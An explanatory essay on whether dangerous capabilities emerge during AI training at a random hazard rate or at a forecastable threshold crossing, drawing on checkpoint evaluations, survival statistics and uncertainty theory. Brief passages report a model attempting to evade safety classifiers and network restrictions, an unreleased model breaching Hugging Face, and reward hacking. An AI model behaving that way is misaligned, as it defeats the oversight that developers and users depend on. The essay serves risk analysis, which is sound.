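# Is the Appearance of Dangerous Capabilities During AI Training a Random Hazard?

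## What it means for a dangerous capability to appear during training

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is a skill that would let an AI model contribute to severe harm if somebody misused the model or if the model acted against its developer's intentions. Examples include finding unknown flaws in well-protected software and using them to break in, and guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A model can acquire such skills without its developers seeking them, because they train it to be good at many things at once, so they test it during training. There are two views of when a test will first come back positive. One is that a capability appears at random, like a machine breakdown, so developers can estimate the odds but can't predict the date. The other is that a capability appears when the model's rising skill reaches a certain level, so developers who have tracked the rise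 can predict roughly when that will happen.

### Training runs, recipes and seeds

A model of this kind is a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is one complete training of the model, in which a program adjusts the weights step by step. Each step uses some of the available compute, which is the arithmetic that the developer's chips perform.

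The run begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and the program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Post-training then turns the text-predictor into an assistant. One part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Anthropic describes pre-training followed by post-training in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products that share one set of weights but have different safeguards.

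Compute is the natural measure of how far a training run has progressed, and a rough guide to what model it will produce. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a scientific review by over 100 experts, recent progress has come from more compute, better algorithms and better data. A developer who changes the data or the algorithm can therefore get a different model with the same amount of compute.

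A training run's recipe is everything the developer fixes beforehand: the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the data, the order of the stages and the many settings. A recipe still leaves some things to chance, such as the weights' starting values and the order in which the data arrive. A single number, the seed, determines these random choices. Two runs with the same recipe and different seeds will finish with different weights, and the only way to learn whether they pick up a given skill at the same point is to do both. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the most capable models, because a full-scale run is very expensive and developers have little commercial reason to repeat one. The evidence on how much luck matters therefore comes from small models and mostly from harmless skills, so it is somewhat weaker as evidence about dangerous capabilities in the largest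 models.

### Checkpoints, evaluations and the line

During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). The developer can evaluate a checkpoint while the run continues by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. The proposal to do this for dangerous capabilities goes back at least to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which recommended that developers forecast the results of a planned run from weaker models and then test at regular intervals during the run. A sufficiently worrying result would justify pausing the run.

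Developers now do something like this, on varying timetables. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Amazon commits to evaluations during training as well as before deployment. Microsoft runs a lighter assessment during pre-training, another when pre-training ends and another before deployment. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and its policy treats the amount of computing as an indicator of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. Anthropic tests several snapshots and bases its final verdict on how the release candidate performs and on the trend in the snapshots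 before it. The trend helps with the verdict only if earlier scores carry information about later ones, and the two pictures of timing disagree about whether they do.

The tests check whether a model has crossed a threshold, which most companies define in words. The cyber example comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the upper level, Critical, if it can discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or can plan and execute sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys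 a High model, but a Critical model needs them while it is still in development. For High, it may therefore be enough to know by the end of the training run whether the model has crossed the threshold, whereas for Critical it also matters when during the run the model crossed it.

The biological example is the threshold Anthropic labels CB-1. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Claude Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, but treats the model as though it does. According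 to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic also treats the later Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

So in practice a crossing is often a cautious judgement without a clear date. To study its timing, we need a more precise definition. The line is the evaluation score at or above which the developer declares a capability dangerous, and the crossing point is the amount of training at which the model's score first reaches the line. Some real policies come close to this. In METR's comparison, Magic, a company that builds coding models, names 50% accuracy on a programming test, LiveCodeBench, as the score that triggers its commitment to full testing for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible, but we can't plot a model's approach to a qualitative threshold on a graph.

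A single score also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes its cyber skill to general gains in ability. The model had improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. "Cyber capability" is evidently several skills, which may cross the threshold at different times, so the date of the crossing will depend on which skill the evaluation weighs most heavily.

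### Ability, inclination and harm

Three events are easy to confuse, though they can happen at quite different times: a model becomes able to do something, it becomes inclined to do it, and someone is harmed.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished the first two, and most later work follows them. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what harm a model could do if a person directed it to, or if its own goals were misdirected. Alignment evaluations measure its propensity to use its abilities to cause harm. The two require different measurements. Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Opus 5 measured how well the model performed when researchers gave it an offensive task. Its monitoring of the same model inside the company measured how often the model misbehaved without being asked to. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers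 or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service.

Harm also requires access to a target and safeguards that fail, and it need not come from the model with the most alarming test results. Two events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrate this. In August the company announced that, based on preliminary evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released, it could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Help Net Security reported at the time that OpenAI was still evaluating the model before making a final determination. Shortly before the announcement, an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that a separate, unreleased model was responsible, and OpenAI said that Astra had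 no part in the breach.

The question of timing here is only about when a model gains a dangerous ability. The ability does no harm until it is used, but Shevlane and colleagues propose, as a rule of caution, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. A developer who follows this rule has to act when the ability appears, however well the model behaves.

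A model's inclinations still affect its measured capabilities. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a test of weapons knowledge, even though it may well have that knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which had not been trained to refuse, but even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Better prompts, extra tools and further training can also bring out abilities that a first test missed, so OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound in the policy text that METR reproduces. These errors make the recorded crossing point later than the true one, and they can make a steady rise look like a jump if testers improve their methods during a run.

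The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reward hacking as a pattern in reinforcement learning in which a model completes tasks in unintended, often risky ways to earn a higher reward. Reward hacking is an inclination rather than a dangerous capability in the sense used here, but it will be useful as evidence later. The behaviour has to turn up at some point in training before the reward can reinforce it, so its timing may help show how much luck is involved when new behaviour appears.

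### Why anyone would use a hazard rate

Reliability engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. A standby pump sits idle until there is a flood, so if it seizes up, nobody notices until the next inspection. Inspecting it every hour would be too expensive, and inspecting it every ten years would be too risky. To choose an interval, engineers use the hazard rate, which is the chance that the pump fails in the next short period given that it has not failed yet. Suppose the hazard is one in a thousand per week, and the owner will accept at most a one in a hundred chance that a working pump fails before the next inspection. The pump should then be inspected about every ten weeks. If the hazard doubles as the pump ages, it should be inspected about every five weeks.

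A new capability can go unnoticed until someone tests a checkpoint for it. Such tests are expensive, especially those that need panels of biologists or trials with human volunteers. The longer the gap between tests, the longer a developer may be training a model that has passed a danger threshold with safeguards meant for one that hasn't. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a preprint that models such testing mathematically, treats late detection as one of the two main ways testing can fail, along with biased estimates of how dangerous AI systems are. It traces both failures partly to uncertainty about how capabilities change over time. Its results come from simulations rather than records of real training runs, so they show how a delay could arise but not how long delays actually are.

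An evaluation during training returns a score as well as a verdict on whether a dangerous capability has appeared, and most of the disagreement over whether such appearances are random grows out of this. A developer seems to learn more from a score of 40 than from a bare "not yet". *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes using these scores to regulate the most capable models. Before training, a firm would estimate what its model will be able to do at various stages, and during training somebody would check the estimates against the evaluations. A large gap would be a sign that the model is developing in ways its makers did not foresee. This makes sense only if capabilities follow a path that can be estimated, and the proposal itself calls for research into how reliable the method would be. Anthropic uses trends across snapshots in its verdicts, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation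 that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which seems a fair reflection of how unsettled the matter is.

### A run with twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer plans a training run with 20 checkpoints, equally spaced in compute. At each checkpoint it gives the model the same cyber evaluation, scored from 0 to 100, and it has set the threshold for dangerous capability at 60. Ten checkpoints are done, all below the threshold. The score was 4 at the first and has risen by 4 points at each one since, reaching 40 at the tenth. The developer must now decide how often to test for the rest of the run, and whether to pay for stronger security today or wait. Real scores would be noisier, and a real developer might doubt that 60 is the right threshold, but the example leaves out both problems to focus on the disagreement about timing.

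If the hazard is constant, the chance of a crossing in the next interval doesn't depend on how many intervals have passed without one. After the ten intervals in this record, the chance of a crossing before checkpoint 11 is therefore the same as it was before checkpoint 1, regardless of how the scores have changed. The threshold framing holds that a capability rises along a largely predictable path and that the event occurs when it crosses the line. Under this framing, the scores have risen steadily and have 20 points to go, so the crossing should come at about checkpoint 15 and is very unlikely at checkpoint 11.

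## Hazard rates and threshold crossings as models of timing

The same three functions can express both answers about checkpoint 11. Let c be the amount of training so far, measured in checkpoints, and let C be the amount at which the run crosses the line. The survival function, S(c), is the chance that C is greater than c, meaning that the run hasn't reached the line after c checkpoints of training. (The name comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death.) The density, f(c), is the chance of crossing per unit of training around c, assessed at the start of the run. The hazard rate, h(c), is the same chance for a run that has reached c without crossing, so h(c) = f(c)/S(c).

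Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs reach checkpoint 12 without crossing the threshold, and 40 of those cross it before checkpoint 13. The density over that interval is about 0.04 per checkpoint, because 40 of the original 1,000 runs crossed. The hazard is about 0.1, because those 40 came from the 400 runs that had not yet crossed.

The cumulative hazard, H(c), adds up the hazard over all the training so far. In a short stretch of length d, a fraction h × d of the remaining runs cross, so the number remaining shrinks by a factor of 1 − h × d. Multiplying these factors together and making the stretches ever shorter gives the fraction of runs remaining at c, S(c) = exp(−H(c)). According to IEEE's reference page *Hazard Function*, the hazard at all times determines the full distribution of failure times. A hazard is a rate rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. If it stays at 2 per checkpoint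 for a whole interval, the chance of a crossing in that interval is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%.

### What a constant hazard asserts

If the hazard is a constant, λ, the survival function is exp(−λc) and the distribution is exponential. The handbook page *Exponential*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that no other distribution has a constant failure rate. It gives the mean as 1/λ and the variance as 1/λ², so the standard deviation equals the mean.

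Setting λ to 1/15 matches the running example, in which the crossing should come at about checkpoint 15. The chance of crossing in any one interval is about 6.4%. Nearly half of all runs would cross before checkpoint 10, and about a quarter would get through all 20 checkpoints without crossing. So even with the right average, a constant hazard implies that the crossing time varies widely from one run to the next.

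Under a constant hazard, a run's chance of crossing the threshold at the next checkpoint does not depend on how long it has gone without crossing. Minitab's *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data* calls this the memoryless property. If a run has not crossed by checkpoint c, its chance of lasting another t checkpoints without crossing is S(c + t)/S(c) = exp(−λt), which does not depend on c. The same guide warns against using the exponential distribution for parts that wear, such as ball bearings. NIST gives the arrival of cosmic-ray particles at a detector as an example of a good fit.

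A model in training changes by learning, much as a pump ages by wearing out. A constant hazard implies that nothing the model has learned so far has made the dangerous capability more likely to appear soon. That is hard to believe of a skill made up of other skills, but easier to believe of a behaviour the model can only discover by chance.

Whether a constant hazard also means "no warning" is a subtler matter. The formula contains only c, so it describes someone who knows how much training has happened and that the run hasn't crossed. It leaves open whether somebody who reads the scores could do better. To deny that the scores give any warning, one has to claim that the hazard is the same whatever the scores have been, which is a much stronger claim. (There is also a modest use of constants that makes neither claim. NIST points out that engineers can approximate any failure-rate curve by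 a series of constants, one for each week or month, and a developer could do the same with one for each interval between checkpoints.)

### Why the hazard falls when runs differ

If each run has a constant hazard but the hazard differs between runs, the overall hazard among the remaining runs falls over time, even though no run's own hazard changes. Statisticians call unobserved differences in hazard frailty. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, consider a population in which 80% of members have a hazard of 0.06 and the other 20% have a hazard of 0.01. The overall hazard starts at 0.05, the average weighted by group size. High-hazard members leave faster, so low-hazard members make up a growing share of those who remain, and the overall hazard falls to about 0.037 by time 25 and about 0.014 by time 75.

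In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, the rate of reoffending among released prisoners falls with time since release. The same fall would appear even if no individual became safer over time, provided some were incorrigible from the start and others had already reformed. Vaupel and Zhang's *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts* relates the change in a population's make-up to the variance of the hazards among those who remain. If each individual's hazard is constant, the overall hazard falls at a rate equal to that variance, so it falls faster when the members differ more. In the 80/20 population, this rate is 0.0004 per unit of time at the start.

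In a comment published with Aalen and Gjessing's *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (2001), Henry Block and Thomas Savits recall that engineers were once puzzled by pooled records of aeroplane air-conditioning systems. The failure rate decreased with age, as if the machines were improving, although the systems' lifetimes were known to be exponential. The rate fell because any mixture of different exponential distributions has a decreasing failure rate.

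The same thing happens with a single run whose constant hazard nobody knows. Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, showed that an observer who is unsure of the rate, and who updates on each period without a failure, will predict a falling hazard whatever prior they began with. "It hasn't happened yet" is evidence that the rate is low. (Which prior to begin with is a question for later.)

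So a falling hazard across many runs could mean that each run becomes safer as it goes on, or that the riskier runs cross early. In another comment on the same article, Niels Keiding notes that when each unit supplies one event time, the data show only the distribution for the whole population and can't be used to separate individual hazards from the spread of frailty. A training run crosses a given threshold for the first time only once, so crossing points alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

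### A crossing that is already fixed also has a hazard

An event can have a hazard even if its timing isn't random. In a printed novel, for example, the murderer's name first appears on the same page in every copy. A reader who doesn't know which page can still assign a hazard, which is the probability that the name appears on the next page given that it hasn't appeared so far.

An observer can assign a hazard rate to a threshold crossing in a training run even if the crossing point is already fixed. Suppose the observer is sure that the crossing will come between checkpoints 10 and 20, and considers every point in that range equally likely. If F(c) is the probability that the crossing comes at or before c, and f(c) is the corresponding density, the observer's hazard is h(c) = f(c)/(1 − F(c)), which is 1/(20 − c) in this range. The hazard is 0.1 per checkpoint at checkpoint 10, 0.2 at checkpoint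 15 and 1 at checkpoint 19. These figures are right for this observer even if the recipe and the seed had fixed the crossing at 13.7 before the run began. Any continuous distribution for the crossing point gives a hazard function in this way. An observer who knows the crossing point exactly has no such function, because their distribution is a single spike with no density.

Economists have two kinds of model for when a company will default on its debts. In a structural model, the company defaults when its value falls to a barrier. In a reduced-form model, default arrives at some hazard rate, which economists call an intensity. *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* (Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues, 2004) constructs a single company that fits both models, even though they look like rival theories of why companies fail.

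Cetin and colleagues model a company whose cash balance fluctuates. If the balance stays below zero for long enough, the company is in serious trouble, and if it then sinks to twice the depth it had at that moment, the company defaults. The managers see the balance, so they can see default approaching. The market sees only whether the balance is above or below zero and, once the serious trouble has started, whether it is above or below the default level. Default therefore comes as a complete surprise to the market. Its exact hazard is zero until the serious trouble starts and 1/(2u) afterward, where u is the time since the start of the spell below zero that led to the trouble.

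The managers' hazard is zero right up to the default. Until then, a balance that moves continuously still has some distance to cover, and the chance that it does so in the next instant is negligible even compared with the length of the instant, so the hazard is zero by definition. In *Information Asymmetry in Pricing of Credit Derivatives* (2010), too, the default intensity is zero with full information and strictly positive when the information arrives late. Jarrow and Protter (2004), in *Structural Versus Reduced Form Models*, conclude that the key difference between the two kinds of model is what information they assume, not whether the default is predictable.

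The cash balance is itself random, and calling a default "predictable" in the mathematical sense means only that someone watching closely can see it coming shortly before it happens. A developer has less information than the managers, and is closer to the investors in an earlier model by Duffie and Lando, which Cetin and colleagues describe. Those investors see the company's value at equally spaced dates with noise added, which is roughly what a developer gets from evaluating each checkpoint. But they learn of a default immediately, whereas nobody announces that a model has acquired a capability.

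Having a hazard function therefore proves nothing about randomness. A person who thinks capabilities appear by luck and a person who thinks they appear on schedule can both write one down, and they could even write down the same one. What they disagree about is what generates it: luck within each run, hidden differences between runs, or an observer's ignorance of a path that is already settled. (What "luck" could mean for a computation that a seed determines is the next section's question.)

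### Scores that drift towards the line

A large family of first-passage models lies between a fixed crossing and a constant hazard. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews them as first-hitting-time models. In each, a quantity changes over time, at least partly at random, and the event occurs when the quantity first reaches a boundary. In one example, the distance between the positions of management and labour drifts unevenly towards zero, and a strike ends when it gets there. Another example is the number of rocket launches needed to put a given number of satellites into orbit.

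For a model in training, the quantity could be the evaluation score. Let ν be the average gain per checkpoint (the drift), σ the standard deviation of that gain (the noise), and a the distance from the starting score to the line. If gains in different stretches of training are independent and normally distributed, the score follows a Wiener process with drift, and the crossing point has an inverse Gaussian distribution.

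The crossing time C has mean a/ν, the distance divided by the speed. At the crossing, the score has risen by exactly a, which equals ν × C plus the accumulated noise, so C differs from a/ν by the accumulated noise divided by ν. The noise gains σ² of variance per checkpoint and C averages a/ν checkpoints, so the accumulated noise has variance aσ²/ν. Dividing by ν² gives the variance of C, aσ²/ν³. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is then σ/√(aν).

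In the running example, the score starts at 0, the threshold is 60 and the average gain is 4 points per checkpoint. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, most gains are between 2 and 6 points. The crossing time then has a mean of 15 checkpoints, a variance of 60 × 4/64 = 3.75, a standard deviation of about 1.9 checkpoints and a coefficient of variation of about 0.13. About one run in a thousand would cross before checkpoint 10, and about one in a hundred would still be below the threshold at checkpoint 20.

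A constant hazard belongs to this family too. Lee and Whitmore include the case where random events arrive at a constant rate and the boundary is m events. The coefficient of variation of the waiting time is then 1/√m. If one event is enough, the waiting time is exponential and the coefficient is 1. Suppose the model in the example gains its points one at a time, through lucky discoveries that arrive at an average of four per checkpoint. It needs 60 of them, so the mean is 15 checkpoints and the coefficient is 1/√60, which is again 0.13. The wait for each discovery is memoryless, but the total wait is still fairly predictable. How predictable the crossing is depends on how many steps the capability needs and whether they are independent, so showing that chance operates at each small step of learning is not enough to show that the crossing is hard to forecast.

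These formulas also show how much the hazard depends on what an observer has seen. Say the run has reached checkpoint 10 without crossing. An observer who believes in a constant hazard with a mean of 15 puts the chance of a crossing before checkpoint 11 at 6.4%. Another accepts the drifting score, with its drift of 4 and noise of 2, but has seen only the verdict "not yet" at each checkpoint. This observer's figure is about 0.8%, and it will climb to about 40% for the interval after checkpoint 15 if the run still hasn't crossed by then. A third has read the latest score, which is 40. With 20 points to go, this observer expects the crossing at checkpoint 15, give or take 1.1 checkpoints, and gives checkpoint 11 practically no chance. (The third figure deserves the least trust, because it relies entirely on the assumption that scores never jump.)

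Some runs may never cross the threshold. If the drift points away from the boundary, Lee and Whitmore give the chance of ever reaching it as exp(−2aν/σ²), where ν is now the speed of retreat. If a score is 20 points short of the threshold and has begun to slip by half a point per checkpoint, with noise of 4, the chance that it ever crosses is about 29%. This could happen in training, since skills can level off or decline when the data change.

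The source of the noise also matters. A test may return slightly different scores for the same checkpoint, but unlike variation in learning, this error doesn't build up from one checkpoint to the next. Lee and Whitmore list measurement error among the extensions that first-passage models still need. Since the crossing point here is the first time the *score* reaches the threshold, a noisy test can record a crossing early, and more frequent testing creates more chances for this to happen.

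### Why a flat hazard does not point to sudden causes

Aalen and Gjessing's main result is that many gradual processes end up with a constant hazard, which sudden shocks like the cosmic rays also produce. So if somebody collected crossing points from many runs and found a flat hazard, that wouldn't show that the capability arrives through sudden shocks.

They illustrate it with a process that moves between five positions in a row, with the event lying just beyond position 1. The process steps towards the event at a rate of 1 and away from it at a rate of 1.5. If many of these processes are started, the number that haven't had the event keeps shrinking, but their distribution over the five positions eventually stops changing, with 3.7% at position 1 and 43% at position 5. Only a process at position 1 can have the event on its next step, and it does so at a rate of 1, so the hazard settles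 at 0.037.

Before the hazard settles, its shape depends on where the process starts. The hazard starts high and falls for processes that start at position 1, rises from zero for those that start at position 5, and rises and then falls for those that start in the middle. Aalen and Gjessing find the same three shapes for a Wiener process with drift, depending on how far from the boundary it starts. Strictly, the hazard of a Wiener process always rises to a peak and then declines, but the peak may come so early or so late that only one of the two phases is visible in practice.

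Aalen and Gjessing apply this to deaths after a heart attack, which are very frequent at first and then much rarer. An earlier analysis, which fitted the data well, explained the decline by frailty, with the most vulnerable patients dying first. Aalen and Gjessing suggest instead that every patient starts out close to death and that those who survive the first days move away from it, which would produce the same decline in the death rate.

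For a Wiener process with drift ν and noise σ, the hazard eventually levels off at (ν/σ)²/2. In the running example this limit is 2 per checkpoint, but at checkpoint 20, when 99% of runs have already crossed, the hazard is only about 1 and still rising. So when a process drifts steadily towards a distant threshold, nearly all crossings happen while the hazard is still rising.

The hazard is flat when progress is weak compared with the noise. For example, a score with no upward trend might wander between 0 and the line at 60, with noise of 10 points per checkpoint. Aalen and Gjessing's formula for this case is π²σ²/8L², where σ is the noise and L is the distance from the floor to the line, which gives about 3.4% per checkpoint. The hazard gets close to that level after about 15 checkpoints and then stays there. From then on, the crossings would look memoryless to someone who saw only pass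 or fail, but someone who read the scores would get plenty of warning, since a run at 55 is far more likely to cross soon than a run at 5.

### The coefficient of variation as a rough guide

Hazard curves take a lot of data to estimate, so a single number is often more practical as a first guide to where a case lies. The coefficient of variation is the obvious choice because it is 0 when every run crosses at the same point and 1 when the hazard is constant. The values below are for the examples so far and one new case, in which half the runs gain 3 points per checkpoint and half gain 5.

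| What produces the crossing | Hazard over time | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed point in every run | Zero until the crossing | 0 |
| Gains of 4 points per checkpoint, noise of 2 | Rises | 0.13 |
| Half the runs gain 3 points, half gain 5, noise of 2 | Rises, dips, rises again | 0.29 |
| No trend, noise of 10, scores between 0 and 60 | Rises, then levels off | 0.82 |
| Constant hazard | Flat | 1 |
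| Vaupel and Yashin's two groups | Falls | 1.73 |

The new case shows the most serious weakness of the coefficient of variation, which is that it depends on which runs are pooled. The slow runs cross at about checkpoint 20 and the fast ones at about checkpoint 12. The coefficient is below 0.15 within each group, but pooling the groups doubles it. If the difference comes from the recipe, a developer who knows which recipe it is using faces very little of that variation. The coefficient is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of runs. To assess the role of luck, that set should be runs that share a recipe and differ in their seeds.

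The table also shows that mixtures of constant hazards have coefficients above 1, and that a score that wanders without any sudden events reaches 0.82, so the coefficient doesn't measure how random the timing is on a scale that ends at 1. A coefficient of 1 doesn't establish a constant hazard either. The drifting score in the running example would have a coefficient of 1 if its noise were about 15.5 points per checkpoint, yet its hazard would still start at zero. With that much noise, the score would fall in about 40% of intervals, so ten steady gains in a row would be very good evidence that the noise is lower. If some runs would never cross the threshold, however long they went on, the mean crossing point doesn't exist, and neither does the coefficient.

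The coefficient of variation also depends on the choice of clock. If the count restarts at checkpoint 10, with the score at 40, the coefficient for the remaining training is 0.22 rather than 0.13, because there is less distance over which the noise can average out. With a constant hazard, it would be 1 from any starting point. On a logarithmic scale, the coefficient also depends on the units. For example, a coefficient of 0.23 in raw compute corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1 in powers of ten. If the average run crosses at 10²⁵ operations, dividing by the mean power of ten gives 0.004, but counting the same compute in units of 10²⁴ operations gives 0.1. The coefficient should therefore refer to raw compute from the start of the run. Lee and Whitmore regard the choice of clock as part of the modelling, and their ideal is a measure of accumulated wear against which a component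 declines so steadily that almost no variation is left. Whether compute is that kind of measure for a dangerous capability is an empirical question. The models in this section come from medicine, engineering and finance, and their formulas apply to training only as far as scores behave like drifting quantities with independent noise.

A few repeated runs could be enough to rule out the extreme view that the hazard is constant. If it were, three runs of the same recipe would have only about a 3% chance of giving crossing points with a sample coefficient of variation below 0.2. For the largest models, though, nobody seems to have published even three runs of the same recipe.

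## Chance and ignorance about a training run

Two runs that share a recipe could reach a dangerous capability at different points because they start from different weights, or because a given chemistry text appears early in one run and late in the other. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs vary too, because the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text and a program draws one of them. These draws determine which attempts can be rewarded, so a lucky early attempt can change what the model tries from then on.

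The draws come from pseudorandom number generators, which are calculations that turn a seed into a long list of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same list. If nothing else varied, a developer could repeat a run exactly by reusing its seed.

Two training runs with the same seed may still drift apart because chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. A calculator that keeps four digits gets 1000 if it adds 0.4 to 1000 twice, but 1001 if it adds the two 0.4s together first. A large training run spreads its sums over thousands of chips, and unless engineers force a fixed order, the order can depend on which chip finishes first. The differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

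Some uncertainty does not come from variation between runs. Once the developer has saved checkpoint 10, that checkpoint either has the dangerous capability or lacks it. A developer who gives it a 10% chance of having the capability is describing their own ignorance, like the reader of the printed novel.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts call uncertainty aleatory if it comes from variation that would recur on repetition, and epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, defines aleatory uncertainty more strictly, as whatever would remain even with perfect knowledge. By that definition, almost none of the uncertainty about a training run is aleatory, because somebody who knew the recipe, the random seed and the order of every addition could calculate the finished weights. But that calculation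 would amount to doing the training run, so this knowledge would give a developer little help in predicting when a dangerous capability will appear.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if they don't. By this definition, the variation between seeds is aleatory for today's developers, who can't work out a seed's effect without doing the run. It would become epistemic if someone learned to predict the effect from the first few hours of training.

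Some engineers draw the distinction differently. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) say that aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure, that epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer, and that no amount of data will reduce the aleatory part. The choice of account rarely matters for a building in the wind, but it does for a computation that a seed determines. The account based on what the modeller can reduce seems better for such a computation, because it is hard to say where in it any irreducible randomness would be.

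Some analysts have questioned whether the labels are worth using. PNNL, a US government laboratory, had difficulty classifying the inputs to a method for assessing safety margins because the method's structure was deterministic. It reported a view that the ambiguity is unimportant if it doesn't affect what decision-makers learn from a study. The US National Academies, in a review of earthquake-risk guidance, noted that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models analysts select, and asked whether analysts need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

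Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the difference matters because shared ignorance can make random events dependent. Suppose five companies are each about to train a model, and each model has a 10% chance of crossing the line. If the 10% comes from separate luck in each run, the chance that at least one model crosses is 41%, and the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the companies use practically the same recipe, and the 10% reflects everybody's uncertainty about whether that recipe produces a model that crosses. Then either all five models cross or none does, and the chance that all five do is 10%. A company considering only its own model gets the same figure in both cases, but a government planning for all five needs to know which case it is in.

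Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector with an unknown rate of false alarms. Experiments can narrow down the rate, but the timing of the next false alarm will still be random.

Li and colleagues show how to separate chance from ignorance in a calculation. In their example, a structure fails if the load on it exceeds its resistance. The resistance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both are normally distributed, so the chance of failure is about 0.27%. If the engineers aren't sure of the averages, other figures are possible too. With an average load of 25, for instance, the same formula gives about 1%. One method that Li and colleagues discuss therefore puts the variation in loads and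 resistances in an inner layer of the calculation, and the engineers' uncertainty about the averages and standard deviations in an outer layer.

The same layers apply to training runs. In the example with a drifting score, runs of one recipe crossed at checkpoint 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 checkpoints. Suppose the developer is also unsure about that average, with a standard deviation of 4. The developer's overall uncertainty about the next run has a standard deviation of about 4.4, mostly from ignorance of the average. Assuming normal distributions, once the developer sees where one run crosses, the standard deviation for a second run of the same recipe falls to about 2.6. With many runs it would approach 1.9 but not fall below it.

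### Repeating a run

According to another National Academies text, one practical test of aleatory uncertainty is whether repeated trials yield different results. Suppose a training run stays below the line through checkpoint 10, and the developer has the money to restart from the beginning. Alice believes the capability appears at a constant hazard of 1/15 per checkpoint. Bob believes the recipe fixes the crossing point, but he doesn't know where it is.

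The first run's pass/fail record may not help to decide between Alice's view and Bob's. Bob could spread his uncertainty over the possible crossing points in the same way that Alice's hazard spreads the crossings of different runs, exponentially with a mean of 15. They would then give the same probability to every record a single run could produce, so no such record could be evidence for one view over the other. For example, both would put the chance of a crossing before checkpoint 11 at 6.4%. If Bob spread his uncertainty differently, some records would be evidence for or against his guess about where the crossing is, but not his belief that it is fixed.

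They would learn more from the scores, since a steady rise suggests that luck plays little part within this run. But even a perfectly smooth curve can't show whether another seed would have produced the same slope.

The developer has three ways to repeat the run:

- **The same seed.** If the seed settles everything that matters, the new run will be a copy of the old one, and Alice and Bob will both have expected that. If the two runs cross at different points, the hardware or something else outside the seed has made a difference. This is a good way to check for that kind of luck, but it can't reveal how much luck there was in the choice of seed.
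- **A new seed.** Bob is certain that the new run will stay below the line through checkpoint 10, because the old one did. Alice gives this a probability of exp(−10/15), or about 51%. An early crossing would prove Bob wrong.
- **A new recipe.** Bob allows the crossing point to move, and Alice can allow the hazard to change. An early crossing is no great embarrassment to either of them. The comparison shows how much the recipe matters, and says very little about luck.

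Developers who train successive models mostly make the last of these comparisons, because they change the recipe each time, but the comparison with a new seed is the one that would settle the argument. One clean repeat with a new seed would only double the odds in Bob's favour, but five would multiply them by 28.

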